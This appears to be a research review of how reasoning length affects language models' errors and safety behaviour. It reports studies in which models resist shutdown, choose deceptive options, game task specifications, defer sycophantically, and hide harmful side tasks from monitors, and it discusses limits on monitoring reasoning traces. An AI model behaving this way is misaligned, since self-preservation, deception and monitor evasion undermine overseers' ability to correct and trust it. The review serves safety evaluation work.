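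$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{R}\sum_r \lVert y-f_r\rVert^2}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{\lVert y-\bar f\rVert^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{R}\sum_r \lVert f_r-\bar f\rVert^2}_{\text{variance}}.$$

Suppose the right answer is A and the model answers 30 times.

| Responses | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 B | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 B, 10 C, 10 D | 2.00 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 33% |
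| 15 A, 15 B | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 27 A, 3 B | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The measure is meant to distinguish the models in the first two rows. Both are always wrong, but one always picks the same wrong option and the other picks various wrong options. In the last row, all three errors are the same, yet error-incoherence is 90% because the wrong answers are far from the model's usual answer, which is right. On a single question with two options, this version of the measure equals the share of right answers. A model that gives the self-preserving answer to the shutdown question in 3 of 30 responses would score 90%, and one that gives it in 27 would score 10%. High error-incoherence can therefore mean that a model rarely fails, even if it always fails in the same way.

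The study's main results for multiple-choice questions use a related formula for comparing probability distributions, but the Brier version gave similar trends.

### Long runs and larger budgets

Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 responses per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and models of the Qwen3 family. The tests included GPQA, the human-written AI-risk questions from Perez and colleagues, and SWE-bench, in which an agent fixes problems in real software. When they asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, its answer switched between (A) and (B) from almost every response to the next. They chose this example for its unusually high variance.

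In every test, errors were more scattered on questions that took longer reasoning on average, but the researchers acknowledge that these questions were also harder. They therefore split the responses to each GPQA question at the median reasoning length, and the runs on each SWE-bench task at the median number of actions. On both benchmarks, the longer half had substantially higher error-incoherence, although the two halves had about the same average accuracy.

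They also varied the requested budget on GPQA, from low to high effort for OpenAI's models and from about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens for Sonnet 4. Larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. The reduction was much smaller than the gap between short and long runs.

The median split has a weakness on GPQA. The 30 responses to each question came from ten prompts, with three responses per prompt, and each prompt had different randomly chosen examples. Some examples may have led to both longer reasoning and unusual answers. On SWE-bench the researchers just ran the same tasks 30 times, so this problem can't explain the result there.

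### Why both results can be true

Suppose a model answers two questions 30 times each. In half of the runs on each question, it gives its usual answer after little reasoning. That answer is right on the first question and wrong on the second. In the other half, it doubts its usual answer, reasons for longer and sometimes switches. These long runs are right 60% of the time on the first question and 40% on the second, and the wrong ones on each question all give the same answer. Now suppose a larger reasoning budget lets the model correct half of its mistakes in the long runs on the first question and changes nothing else.

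| Runs | Accuracy | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Short runs, small budget | 50% | 0% |
| Long runs, small budget | 50% | 48% |
| All runs, small budget | 50% | 32% |
| All runs, large budget | 55% | 28% |

Long runs are as accurate as short ones because doubt raises accuracy on one question and lowers it on the other. The long runs' errors are far more scattered, but the larger budget still reduces the scatter slightly. Both of the study's findings therefore appear in the same model, and extra tokens don't scatter its errors in either case.

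Another explanation for the median split, offered by one critic, is that a long argument can make more of the options seem plausible than a short one can. If that were the main reason, asking o3-mini and o4-mini for longer reasoning should also have scattered their errors, but it didn't. Hägele and colleagues suggest that larger budgets help models backtrack and correct errors. To look for signs of this, they counted how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" in its traces. On GPQA the count had no clear relationship with error-incoherence, and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, more frequent "Wait"s went with more scattered errors. But these were natural traces too, and a confused model probably both writes "Wait" more often and answers less consistently.

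A run that was unusually long for its task may be worth repeating, because another run is more likely to end differently. But the budget results give no reason to expect that o3-mini or o4-mini would make more consistent errors with a smaller budget.

### Will the failures of advanced AI be incoherent?

Hägele and colleagues forecast that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than consistent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry. More capable systems will take on harder tasks that need more reasoning and actions, and long reasoning is associated with scattered errors.

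For language models, the evidence for that last step comes mostly from natural length. If longer reasoning itself scattered errors, larger budgets should have scattered them too. In the study's one experiment where the researchers set the length, errors did become more scattered with every step. But that experiment used tiny models, of at most 5 million parameters, that imitated an optimization algorithm on a simple mathematical function, so it is hard to say what the result implies for a model that reasons in words and can notice its own mistakes.

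The forecast might still hold if difficulty, rather than length, makes errors scattered. The comparison between questions fits that idea, but a task that is hard for today's models may be easy for the systems in the forecast. As models in the Qwen3 family got larger, their errors became less scattered on easy questions and somewhat more scattered on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues call the trend on the hardest questions noisy.

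There is also evidence that reasoning can make errors more alike. Althoubi compared two Qwen3 models with thinking switched on and off, using the same weights and eight responses per problem. Two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with thinking on, in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. For the smaller model on GPQA, the chance of a match rose from 65% to 77%. The result held when Althoubi used only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes. An advantage of this measure over error-incoherence is that it ignores right answers. However, the study compared thinking with no thinking, and Ghosal and colleagues found that answers became more varied when they forced models to continue past their natural stopping point. More reasoning may well make errors more alike up to some length and less alike beyond it.

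Other studies have found consistent errors without varying reasoning length. In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026), models predicted the effects of real policies. On a set of counterintuitive cases, a majority vote over ten responses raised accuracy only from 69% to 71.9%, because the models kept giving the same wrong answer. *MortarBench* (2026), which tests agents on mortgage applications, gave each question with two different sets of documents. Depending on the model, an error on the second version was between 3 and 10.7 times as likely after an error on the first as after a correct answer. *MortarBench* attributes most errors to false beliefs rather than chance, but the ratio is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because random errors can also raise it. The ratio would be 3 if half of the questions were trivial and a model got each of the others wrong at random half the time.

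I would therefore not put much weight on the forecast.

### Criticisms and replies

Soon after the paper appeared, RobertM (2026) objected in *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the paper's definition of incoherence differs from the ordinary meaning of the word. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as highly incoherent, although it hardly ever fails. RobertM also argued that the results on model size were mixed at best and that the experiments didn't justify conclusions about future alignment problems, but accepted that the paper could honestly have reported a link between incoherence and task length.

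Two of the researchers replied to RobertM. One agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term, and conceded that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. The other apologized for a hastily written blog post but defended the paper, and called the relationship between task length and error-incoherence "extremely robust". The revised blog post uses "error incoherence" and calls the results "a piece of evidence" for the forecast, where the original called them "evidence". It also lists the contrast between natural length and budgets as one of its four findings, but doesn't use it when discussing what the results mean for AI safety.

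Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* that a perfectly coherent model may give varying answers because a question is ambiguous or because it has no preference between the options. They wrote 175 questions designed to avoid both problems, sampled each model 20 times per question, and had a language model group the responses into incompatible positions. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI averaged the equivalent of only 1.06 positions per question. The questions were short and clear, so the result is little evidence about errors on hard tasks. But it suggests that some of the variation on safety questions, perhaps including Sonnet 4's answers about being disconnected, comes from the questions themselves. They also reanalyzed the data from *The Hot Mess of AI* and report that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend with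 model size.

### Long wrong answers about other people's beliefs

Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others believe, want or feel. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on three benchmarks for it. The hardest, HiToM, has questions about beliefs nested up to four levels deep, such as what one character thinks another believes. On HiToM, DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers clustered in very long responses of around 8,000 to 10,000 characters. The pattern was weaker on ToMATO, which uses conversations, and weakest on ToMBench, which covers a wide range of mental states.

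Gong and colleagues also raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Accuracy on ToMATO and ToMBench barely changed. But on HiToM, where wrong answers had been long, o3's accuracy fell from 83.8% at the lowest effort to 69.3% at the highest. The natural and controlled designs therefore both suggest that longer reasoning is associated with lower accuracy on the hardest benchmark, and that the effect is weaker or absent on the easier ones.

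Even this agreement is partial, because the two designs covered different models. OpenAI doesn't disclose the full reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, so Gong and colleagues left them out of the natural-length analysis. Question difficulty also affects that analysis, since DeepSeek-R1's long wrong answers came mainly from questions with more levels of nested belief. Its accuracy fell from 98.8% on questions with no nested beliefs to 19.6% on questions with four levels.

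An output limit may also have affected the results. Gong and colleagues capped responses at 2,048 tokens wherever they could set a limit. English text has roughly four or five characters per token, so a response that reached the cap would be about 8,000 to 10,000 characters long, the length at which DeepSeek-R1's errors peaked. If the cap applied to DeepSeek-R1, many of its long wrong answers may be unfinished. The cap could also have lowered o3's accuracy at high effort by leaving too few tokens for an answer.

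It could also explain why stopping early helped. When Gong and colleagues stopped R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's reasoning after it had repeatedly written "wait", its accuracy on HiToM rose from 57.1% to 70.1%. The model may have gained from less reasoning, or it may just have answered before it ran out of tokens. Counting the responses that reached the token limit would help separate these explanations.

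## What has been found about reasoning length and safety-relevant behavior?

Models behave more safely with longer reasoning in some tests and less safely in others. Much of the strongest evidence comes from comparing thinking with no thinking, which doesn't show how a model that already thinks behaves when it thinks for longer. Several of the effects shrink or reverse when the no-thinking condition is excluded.

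### Willingness to be shut down

Gema and colleagues gave their nine models human-written questions from 15 of the categories on advanced AI risk. In the Survival Instinct category, which includes the shutdown question, Claude Sonnet 4's willingness to be turned off fell from 60% to 47% as its reasoning got longer. For OpenAI's o3 it rose from 72% to 76%, and for DeepSeek-R1 it stayed between 71% and 72%.

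All of these results come from the controlled setup, so the wording of the request could explain some of the trends.

Survival Instinct is also unusual in how many clear trends it shows. In the paper's summary table, 112 of the 135 combinations of category and model showed no clear trend. Six of the 23 that did were in Survival Instinct, and Gema and colleagues chose to focus on it because its trends were clear. With 135 combinations, a few clear trends could appear by chance. Willingness to be turned off consistently fell only for Sonnet 4, and it rose for o3-mini, o3, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B.

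The fall from 60% to 47% includes the step from no thinking to some thinking. The paper gives figures only for the two ends, so they don't show how much of the fall came from switching thinking on and how much from reasoning for longer. Switching thinking on would account for most of the fall if the sequence were 60, 49, 48 and 47%, but a sequence of 60, 57, 52 and 47% would mean that much of it came from longer reasoning.

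Sonnet 4's written answers suggest that switching thinking on mattered a lot. Without thinking, it typically denied having any sense of self-preservation. With a budget of 1,024 tokens, it already acknowledged a preference for continuing to operate, mostly in practical terms. With 16,384 tokens, it wrote more emotionally, describing "a deep reluctance" to lose its interactions with people. But a more emotional explanation doesn't necessarily come with a different answer letter, so the examples don't show how much of the 13 points came from each of the two increases in thinking.

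On some other questions, the change came mainly from switching thinking on. Several models gave fewer of the desired answers about corrigibility (willingness to accept changes to their goals) once they reasoned at all, and their answers then mostly leveled off as reasoning got longer. The rise for o3 must have another cause, since o3 was not tested without thinking.

The two-option format may also exaggerate Sonnet 4's objections. In one published example with the largest budget, the model wrote that it was unsure whether it had real feelings about being unplugged, and chose "not okay" as the more honest way to convey a subtle reluctance. That answer counts the same as a firm refusal to be shut down.

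### Honesty when it has a cost

*Think Before You Lie*, from researchers at Google DeepMind and two universities, tested more reasoning lengths on a different behavior, honesty. Each of its dilemmas offers an honest option and a deceptive one, and the honest option requires giving something up. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and the user would lose a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000 by correcting the mistake.

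The researchers measured the probability that a model gave to each option's letter. They took the baseline measurement immediately after the dilemma. In the other conditions, they first asked the model to deliberate for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences, or without a stated length. They tested six open-weight models from the Gemma, Qwen and Olmo families, with 4 to 30 billion parameters.

Without deliberation, the models favored honesty about 80% of the time, and less often when honesty meant giving up more. Deliberation made them more honest in all three model families, and longer deliberation generally had a larger effect. Since the researchers set the lengths, this trend can't be the result of harder dilemmas prompting longer reasoning.

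This is still an effect of the request, and part of it doesn't depend on length. The paper reports that just asking a model to reason could lead it to the honest option before it had written any reasoning. The gap between no deliberation and one sentence therefore includes an effect of the wording. The increase from 1 to 64 sentences is better evidence about length, although a request for 64 sentences may also suggest that the dilemma is serious. These six models also weren't specifically trained to write reasoning traces, unlike Gemini 3 Flash, whose thinking level made little difference.

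The researchers also forced an answer after every sentence of a trace. They defined an honest stretch as a run of consecutive sentences after which the forced answer was honest. Honest stretches were longer than deceptive ones and tended to lengthen as the trace went on. The average correlation between length and position was 0.77 for honest stretches and 0.57 for deceptive ones.

The researchers compared readings from different points in the same trace, so differences between dilemmas can't explain the results. But they used only traces whose final answer differed from the immediate one, and selected equal numbers that switched in each direction. The readings therefore show how stable each leaning was, but not whether reasoning makes models more honest overall. The evidence for that comes from comparing requested lengths.

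Another test in *Think Before You Lie* examined whether a model's final choice can be predicted from its reasoning. The researchers took traces from the largest Gemma model, half ending in honest choices and half in deceptive ones, and cut each trace just before it revealed the decision. Gemini 3 Flash then predicted the choice, using three different prompts. It was right on about 97% of the honest traces and 53% of the deceptive ones. The paper describes the result on deceptive traces as no better than chance.

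That description is too pessimistic, because the traces did contain some information about the deceptive choices. In 100 honest and 100 deceptive traces, these rates would give about 3 false alarms and 53 correct predictions of deception, so a prediction of deception would be right about 95% of the time. Labeling 56 of the 200 traces deceptive at random would catch only about 28 of the deceptive ones. The raters still missed almost half of the deceptive choices, which is a serious problem for anyone who monitors reasoning.

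Dishonesty can also lengthen reasoning. In *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (2026), models used more reasoning tokens when instructed to answer untruthfully. The effect held across the moral domains tested, except in a Gemma model on one type of reasoning. In ordinary logs, dishonest answers could therefore have longer traces even if longer reasoning never made a model dishonest.

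### Breaking employment law under pressure

Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt (2026), in *HireWatch*, tested whether models would select job interview questions that are unlawful under US federal law. The model chooses 25 questions from a bank of 200, of which 50 are unlawful, such as "Are you pregnant?" The outcome is the illegal selection rate:

$$\text{ISR} = \frac{\text{number of unlawful questions selected}}{\text{number of questions selected}}.$$

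Most of the experiments ran with thinking off or minimal, but one compared three thinking settings under different amounts of pressure. With only a job description, the three models chose almost no unlawful questions, whereas choosing at random would give 25% on average. Other prompts added a hiring manager's memo asking about candidates' home life and health, or a company policy requiring those topics. Each figure is an average over 100 trials.

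| Model | Pressure | Off | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Manager's memo | 51.1% | 35.5% | 34.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Company policy | 63.4% | 80.0% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | Manager's memo | 8.4% | 12.0% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | Company policy | 20.0% | 35.1% | 35.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Manager's memo | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Company policy | 14.5% | 17.3% | 22.8% |

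Under the company policy, switching thinking from off to low clearly raised the rate for Gemini and Qwen. For Gemini, "off" was a request for minimal reasoning, and the researchers could not confirm that the model did no reasoning. Switching from low to high didn't raise the rate further. Gemini's reasoning roughly doubled, from 2,058 to 4,295 tokens, while its rate fell by about 9 points. Qwen's reasoning grew by only 11%, so its flat result is weak evidence about the effect of longer reasoning.

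The kind of pressure also mattered. Under the manager's memo, Gemini's average fell by almost 16 points when thinking went from off to low. But the median difference between matched trials was zero, and the change was not statistically significant.

Sonnet 4.6 seems to get steadily worse under the company policy as thinking goes from off to low to high, but the increase from off to low was not statistically significant either (p = 0.39), and the paper reports no test of low against high. The researchers also had to raise the temperature from 0 to 1 when they switched thinking on. They scored refusals as 0%, and 10% of the low-effort trials contained no selections. Leaving out trials without selections gives 15.3% for off, 19.2% for low and 23.8% for high, so the trend doesn't depend on how refusals were scored.

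A more serious problem is that many of Sonnet 4.6's responses didn't contain exactly 25 questions. In the main experiment, without thinking, counting only responses with exactly 25 questions lowered its average across all pressure levels from 2.47% to 0.10%. Nearly all of its 14.5% under the company policy must therefore come from responses with more or fewer questions. The frequency of these responses closely follows the apparent trend.

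| Sonnet 4.6 under the company policy | Off | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with exactly 25 questions | 78 | 70 | 70 |
| Responses with no questions | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| Responses with another number of questions | 17 | 20 | 26 |
| Illegal selection rate over all 100 responses | 14.5% | 17.3% | 22.8% |
| Rate in the irregular responses if they contain all the unlawful questions | 86% | 86% | 88% |

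Sonnet 4.6 selects almost no unlawful questions in its other responses, so it would be odd for it to fill these with them. It may sometimes have listed the unlawful questions to explain why it would not ask them, and the scoring program may have counted them as selections. Until someone reads the responses to find out, the rise from 14.5% to 22.8% is poor evidence that more thinking makes Sonnet 4.6 select unlawful questions more often.

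### Refusing harmful requests

Two studies of harmful requests seem to reach opposite conclusions. In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that models were safest without any thinking. They tested six models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, all trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The test used 310 harmful requests from StrongReject and 250 from WildJailbreak, whose prompts are written to trick a model into complying.

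The study compared four amounts of thinking. For no thinking, the researchers gave the model an empty trace. For short thinking, they inserted a sentence in the model's voice saying it could answer "without thinking much". In the third condition, they let the model think naturally. In the fourth, they forced it to continue when it tried to stop, sometimes by adding "Wait", until they had blocked ten attempts or the model had written 10,000 tokens. The table shows the share of safe responses for two of the models.

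| Model and test | No thinking | Short | Natural | Forced to continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, StrongReject | 99.7% | 94.2% | 36.4% | 42.2% |
| 7 billion parameters, WildJailbreak | 89.2% | 64.0% | 49.6% | 52.0% |
| 70 billion parameters, StrongReject | 99.7% | 99.7% | 55.3% | 86.9% |
| 70 billion parameters, WildJailbreak | 98.8% | 94.8% | 67.2% | 73.6% |

On both tests, all six models were safest without thinking and least safe at their natural reasoning length. Forcing them to continue reasoning made them safer again. Reasoning would therefore appear to reduce safety if natural thinking were compared only with no thinking, and to improve it if natural thinking were compared only with forced thinking.

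In the same paper, Jiang and colleagues found that unsafe responses of natural length tended to be longer than safe ones. This would also have been misleading evidence about the effect of reasoning length, because they measured the whole response, including the answer. A refusal can take one sentence while a detailed harmful answer takes pages, so complying with a harmful request can itself make a response long. When the researchers lengthened the thinking themselves, safety improved.

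The size of the gains is harder to interpret. The inserted sentence and "Wait" both carry hints, and the paper doesn't test neutral alternatives. The researchers also judged the reasoning and the answer together, so an empty trace removes one place where harmful text can appear. In a separate analysis of the StrongReject responses, 22.4% had an unsafe trace but a safe answer. These cases may explain part of the gap between natural thinking and no thinking, but the gap is often much larger than that. Both tests contain only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would score 100%.

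Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Is Reasoning Capability Enough for Safety in Long-Context Language Models?*, divided harmful requests into parts and scattered the parts through a long text, so the harmful purpose became clear only when the model combined them. They varied the effort setting of the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, and safe responses rose from 27.0% at low effort to 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high.

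This is some of the clearest evidence that more reasoning can make a model safer, because the same model reasons in every condition and the effect is very large. The effort setting also changed the actual length of the reasoning, from roughly 50 tokens at low effort to 220 at medium and 599 at high, although Hu and Wang found that it hardly changed the same model's reasoning length on arithmetic. High effort helped most when the surrounding text was longest, raising the share of safe responses from 12% to 63%. With no surrounding text, the share rose from 72% to 92%, and almost all of that increase came between low and medium effort.

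The scoring was lenient, however. A response counted as unsafe only if another model gave it the maximum score for harmfulness, so some of the "safe" responses may be partly harmful.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. When Fu and colleagues put the harmful request in the text in one piece, GPT-OSS-120B responded safely at least 98% of the time. Most requests in StrongReject are similarly explicit. A model may be able to refuse such requests without thinking, but it may not be able to do so when it has to work out a request's purpose. The studies also used different models, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the requests.

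Recognizing openly harmful content seems to take little reasoning. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, trained classifiers that reason before judging whether a prompt or response is harmful. A classifier trained on one-sentence traces, averaging 15 tokens, scored 0.841 on their main accuracy measure, the same as one trained on traces of about 300 tokens. On unfamiliar safety policies, the classifier trained on longer traces did slightly better (0.878 against 0.854). Each length required a separately trained classifier, and the task tests whether a model can recognize harm, so these results are only indirect evidence about how a model would behave.

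### Reward hacking

In reward hacking, also called specification gaming, a model exploits a flaw in how a task is set up or scored instead of doing what the designer intended. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared low and high reasoning in six models. The two levels were budgets of 2,480 and 16,000 tokens for the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the providers' low and high settings for the others.

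All six models exploited their tasks more often at high effort, although the error bars overlapped for three of them. An increase in all six would happen by chance only one time in 64 if effort made no difference and the models' results were independent, but they aren't fully independent because the models faced the same tasks. The paper calls the effect weakly positive, which seems fair.

The two Claude models exploited their tasks at least as often with no reasoning as with any other setting. Comparing no reasoning with high reasoning would therefore have suggested that reasoning reduces reward hacking, or at least does not increase it, while comparing low with high suggests that reasoning makes reward hacking more frequent.

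The averages also combine opposite effects. For every model, more reasoning reduced exploitation on at least one task. On a sales task, the Claude models exploited the setup less often with more reasoning, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so more often.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy includes giving up a correct answer because the user disagrees with it. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared direct answers with answers that followed step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning generally made the final decisions less sycophantic, but in some cases the model still deferred to the user and supported its answer with a one-sided argument or a false calculation. Counting sycophantic final answers doesn't measure how well a model disguises its deference.

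*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) likewise reports that with maximum reasoning, models answered correctly where they had otherwise deferred. This fits the idea that reasoning helps a model keep to a fact it can work out. It is weaker evidence about matters of opinion, which have no correct answer. Feng, Chen and colleagues found more sycophancy on subjective tasks.

The relationship nearly disappears when models reason at their natural length. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) found only weak correlations between trace length and sycophantic answers in models that process images as well as text, and the direction of the correlation varied with the model and the kind of pressure. Reasoning could still affect sycophancy. If it helps a model resist pressure, but conflict with the user also makes the model's traces longer, the two effects could cancel out.

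### Deception in a game

*Lies We Can See* (2026) used a game in which one player, the imposter, secretly eliminates the others while pretending to be on their side. When GPT-5-mini played the imposter, high reasoning effort lowered its win rate from 58% to 21%. The high-effort condition had 24 matches, and the paper presents the result as exploratory.

At high effort, the model won less often. Its plans show that it kept postponing attacks until there were no witnesses, which gave the other players time to complete their tasks. The model became more cautious, but the result doesn't show that it became more honest. A safety team that used win rate to measure deceptive tendencies would wrongly conclude that the model had become less deceptive.

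### Does the direction depend on the behavior, the model or the design?

The table gives the direction of each effect as reasoning increases.

| Behavior | Design | Direction with more reasoning | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting shutdown (Gema and colleagues) | Budget instruction, including no thinking; effort settings for OpenAI's models | Less safe for Sonnet 4, safer for o3, flat for DeepSeek-R1 | Moderate for Sonnet 4, with the role of length unclear; weak for o3 |
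| Honest choices (*Think Before You Lie*) | Requested number of sentences | Safer | Fairly strong for the open models; almost no effect of thinking level in Gemini 3 Flash |
| Unlawful questions under company policy (Nghiem and colleagues) | Thinking off, low or high | Less safe for Gemini and Qwen when switched on, then no further rise | Strong for switching on; weak for length; Sonnet 4.6 unclear |
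| Refusing open harmful requests (Jiang and colleagues) | Empty or short trace, natural length, forced continuation | Less safe from none to natural, safer from natural to forced | Strong for no thinking; moderate for forcing |
| Refusing scattered harmful requests (Fu and colleagues) | Effort setting | Safer | Strong, in one model |
| Reward hacking (*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*) | Budget or effort setting | Slightly less safe from low to high | Weak, but in all six models |
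| Sycophancy (Feng, Chen and colleagues) | Direct answer or reasoning | Generally safer | Moderate for reasoning at all; says little about length |
| Sycophancy (*Talked Out of the Truth*) | Natural length | Mixed | Weak correlations |
| Winning as a deceptive player (*Lies We Can See*) | Effort setting | Fewer wins | Exploratory, and unclear as a measure of safety |

Reasoning can affect the same behavior in opposite directions. In two studies that measured whether models refuse harmful requests, reasoning lowered safety in one, where the requests were open, and raised it in the other, where they were scattered. The effects on honesty and resistance to sycophancy look more consistent, but most of that evidence compares reasoning with no reasoning or comes from fairly small models.

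The effect of reasoning depends on the model. Sonnet 4 and o3 moved in opposite directions on the same survival questions, as did the Claude models and o3 on the same sales task. The effect also depends on the task, since more reasoning increased reward hacking on some tasks and reduced it on others within each model. A change of memo alone may have reversed the effect of thinking on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

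A study's design has the most predictable influence on its results, because it determines which comparison the study makes. Including a condition without thinking can change the direction of the effect, as it did for reward hacking in the Claude models and for responses to harmful requests in the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Among the studies that compared two or more amounts of thinking, the largest effect is the improvement in GPT-OSS-120B's refusals, and the most widespread is the slight increase in reward hacking. Even studies that all varied effort settings found effects in both directions, so differences in design can't explain all of the disagreement.

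## How should a propensity evaluation vary the reasoning budget?

How an evaluation should vary the reasoning budget depends on its purpose. Gema and colleagues recommend testing models across a range of reasoning lengths, which could describe at least three different experiments. A design that suits one of them can give misleading results in another.

### Three questions

"How does this model behave as people use it?" calls for the default setting and natural length. If customers use several levels, the evaluator can test each one and weight the results by use:

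$$P(\text{behavior in use}) = \sum_b w_b\, f(b),$$

where $f(b)$ is the share of responses that show the behavior at level $b$, and $w_b$ is that level's share of all use. The evaluator doesn't need to know why the levels differ.

Whether more reasoning changes the behavior is a causal question, so the researcher has to assign the reasoning budgets, either at random or by running every test item at every budget.

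To find out how bad a model's behavior can get at any reasoning budget, an evaluator needs to search the whole range, including budgets that hardly anyone uses. The evaluator may also search over prompts.

Here are some invented results for the shutdown question.

| Level | Share of use | Self-preserving answers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 4% |
| Medium (default) | 70% | 6% |
| Maximum | 10% | 15% |

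Across all use, the model gives the self-preserving answer 6.5% of the time. Raising the reasoning budget from low to maximum increases the rate by 11 percentage points, and the worst-case rate is at least 15%. A test at only the default budget would give 6%, which is close to the rate across all use, but we could infer little from it about the effect of the budget or the worst case.

A model's worst behavior may not occur at the highest reasoning budget. In LinuxArena, a test reported in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026), an agent does ordinary work on a computer while following instructions to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about 22% of attempts with thinking off and 13% with it on. Because the agent is told to do the harmful task, this measures ability more than propensity. Anthropic's *System Card*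 for Claude Fable 5 (2026) has a milder example in its change log, where the company corrected the effort level at which the model did best on Vending-Bench, a test of running a simulated business, from maximum to high.

The LinuxArena test was a good search for the worst case, but it is a poor measure of the effect of thinking. Anthropic tried many prompts and reported the most successful one for each thinking setting, so the results being compared may come from different prompts. The monitor could also read the agent's reasoning, so it had more evidence when thinking was on.

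Searching for the reasoning budget with the highest rate of a behavior also tends to exaggerate that rate. Suppose the true rate is 10% at all five budget levels, and the evaluator collects 100 responses at each. The highest of the five measured rates will average about 13.5% by chance. The evaluator should therefore run the worst level again and report the rate from the new responses.

### A sweep in five steps

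For the causal question, the basic design is a budget sweep, which runs the same test at several requested budgets:

1. Choose levels that grow by a constant ratio, and include thinking off, the default and the maximum.
2. Run every scenario at every level several times, in random order.
3. Keep the rest of the prompt and all other settings identical.
4. Record the realized length of every response.
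5. Confirm that the levels changed the length before looking at any trend in behavior.

Spacing token budgets by a constant ratio makes sense because adding 1,000 tokens to a budget of 1,000 doubles the room for reasoning, while adding them to a budget of 31,000 hardly changes it. For example, starting at 1,024 tokens and multiplying by four gives budgets of 1,024, 4,096, 16,384 and 65,536. If a model has named effort levels, the researcher can use all of them. At least two levels need thinking turned on, since otherwise the sweep only compares thinking with not thinking. A third level with thinking on shows whether the trend curves.

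Turning thinking off doesn't remove all reasoning, so "no written reasoning" is a more accurate label for the lowest level than "no reasoning". The UK government's AI Security Institute published results on this in December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. According to a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), without any written working OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the hardest problems earlier models could solve this way would take about six minutes. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that this ability improves as the underlying model gets better at predicting text, so it will probably keep growing.

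Running every scenario at every reasoning budget ensures that no budget gets harder or more provocative scenarios than another. Randomizing the order protects against changes over time, such as the provider updating the model halfway through the experiment.

It can be hard to change the reasoning budget while keeping everything else the same. In Gema and colleagues' controlled prompts, for example, a keyword changed along with the budget. Some providers require a different temperature when thinking is on, in which case the researcher can use that temperature with thinking off too. The output limit should be high enough at every budget level to leave room for an answer after a long trace.

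The model that responds may also change during a sweep. Anthropic's safety filters sometimes pass a request to another model, and in one test of Fable 5.1 as a coding agent, the older Claude Opus 4.8 produced 95% of the valid responses. If the filters do this more often at some reasoning levels than at others, the sweep will compare different models without anyone noticing. Researchers should record which model produced each response, or turn the filters off if they can.

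Counting the reasoning tokens, as in the last step, would have caught a real mistake after a few runs. Gray Swan, a security company that tests whether Claude agents obey malicious instructions hidden in files and web pages, found that its earlier runs labeled "without thinking" for Claude 5 models had in fact used thinking. The default had changed, so thinking was on whenever a request didn't mention it.

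A reasoning-effort setting can also work as intended and still produce almost no change in length. SHADE-Arena, like LinuxArena, gives an agent a harmful side task to hide from a monitor. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 on it with thinking off, at low effort and at maximum effort, and the success rate hardly differed. But the model wrote very little reasoning even at maximum effort, so the result shows that it can carry out these side tasks without much written reasoning, but not how well it would do if it reasoned at length.

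This check is best done in a small pilot where the researcher looks only at the lengths. The researcher can set a threshold beforehand, for example that the median length at the top level must be at least four times the median at the lowest level with thinking on. If the pilot misses this threshold, the sweep can still measure the setting's effect, but the researcher should change the scenarios or the method of control before making any claims about length.

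### Arms that separate the artifacts

An evaluation that varies the reasoning budget in only one way can't separate the effect of reasoning from other effects of asking the model to reason. Running the same scenarios under additional conditions can help.

One arm mentions a budget in the prompt but doesn't enforce it. This measures the combined effect of the wording and any change in reasoning length that the model makes in response. Another arm enforces a budget without mentioning it, by cutting off the trace and forcing an answer. This limits how long the model can reason without changing the prompt's wording. Researchers who can do both can also combine them, as in this invented example.

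| Self-preserving answers | Trace cut at 1,024 tokens | Trace cut at 16,384 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt mentions 1,024 tokens | 30% | 31% |
| Prompt mentions 16,384 tokens | 38% | 39% |

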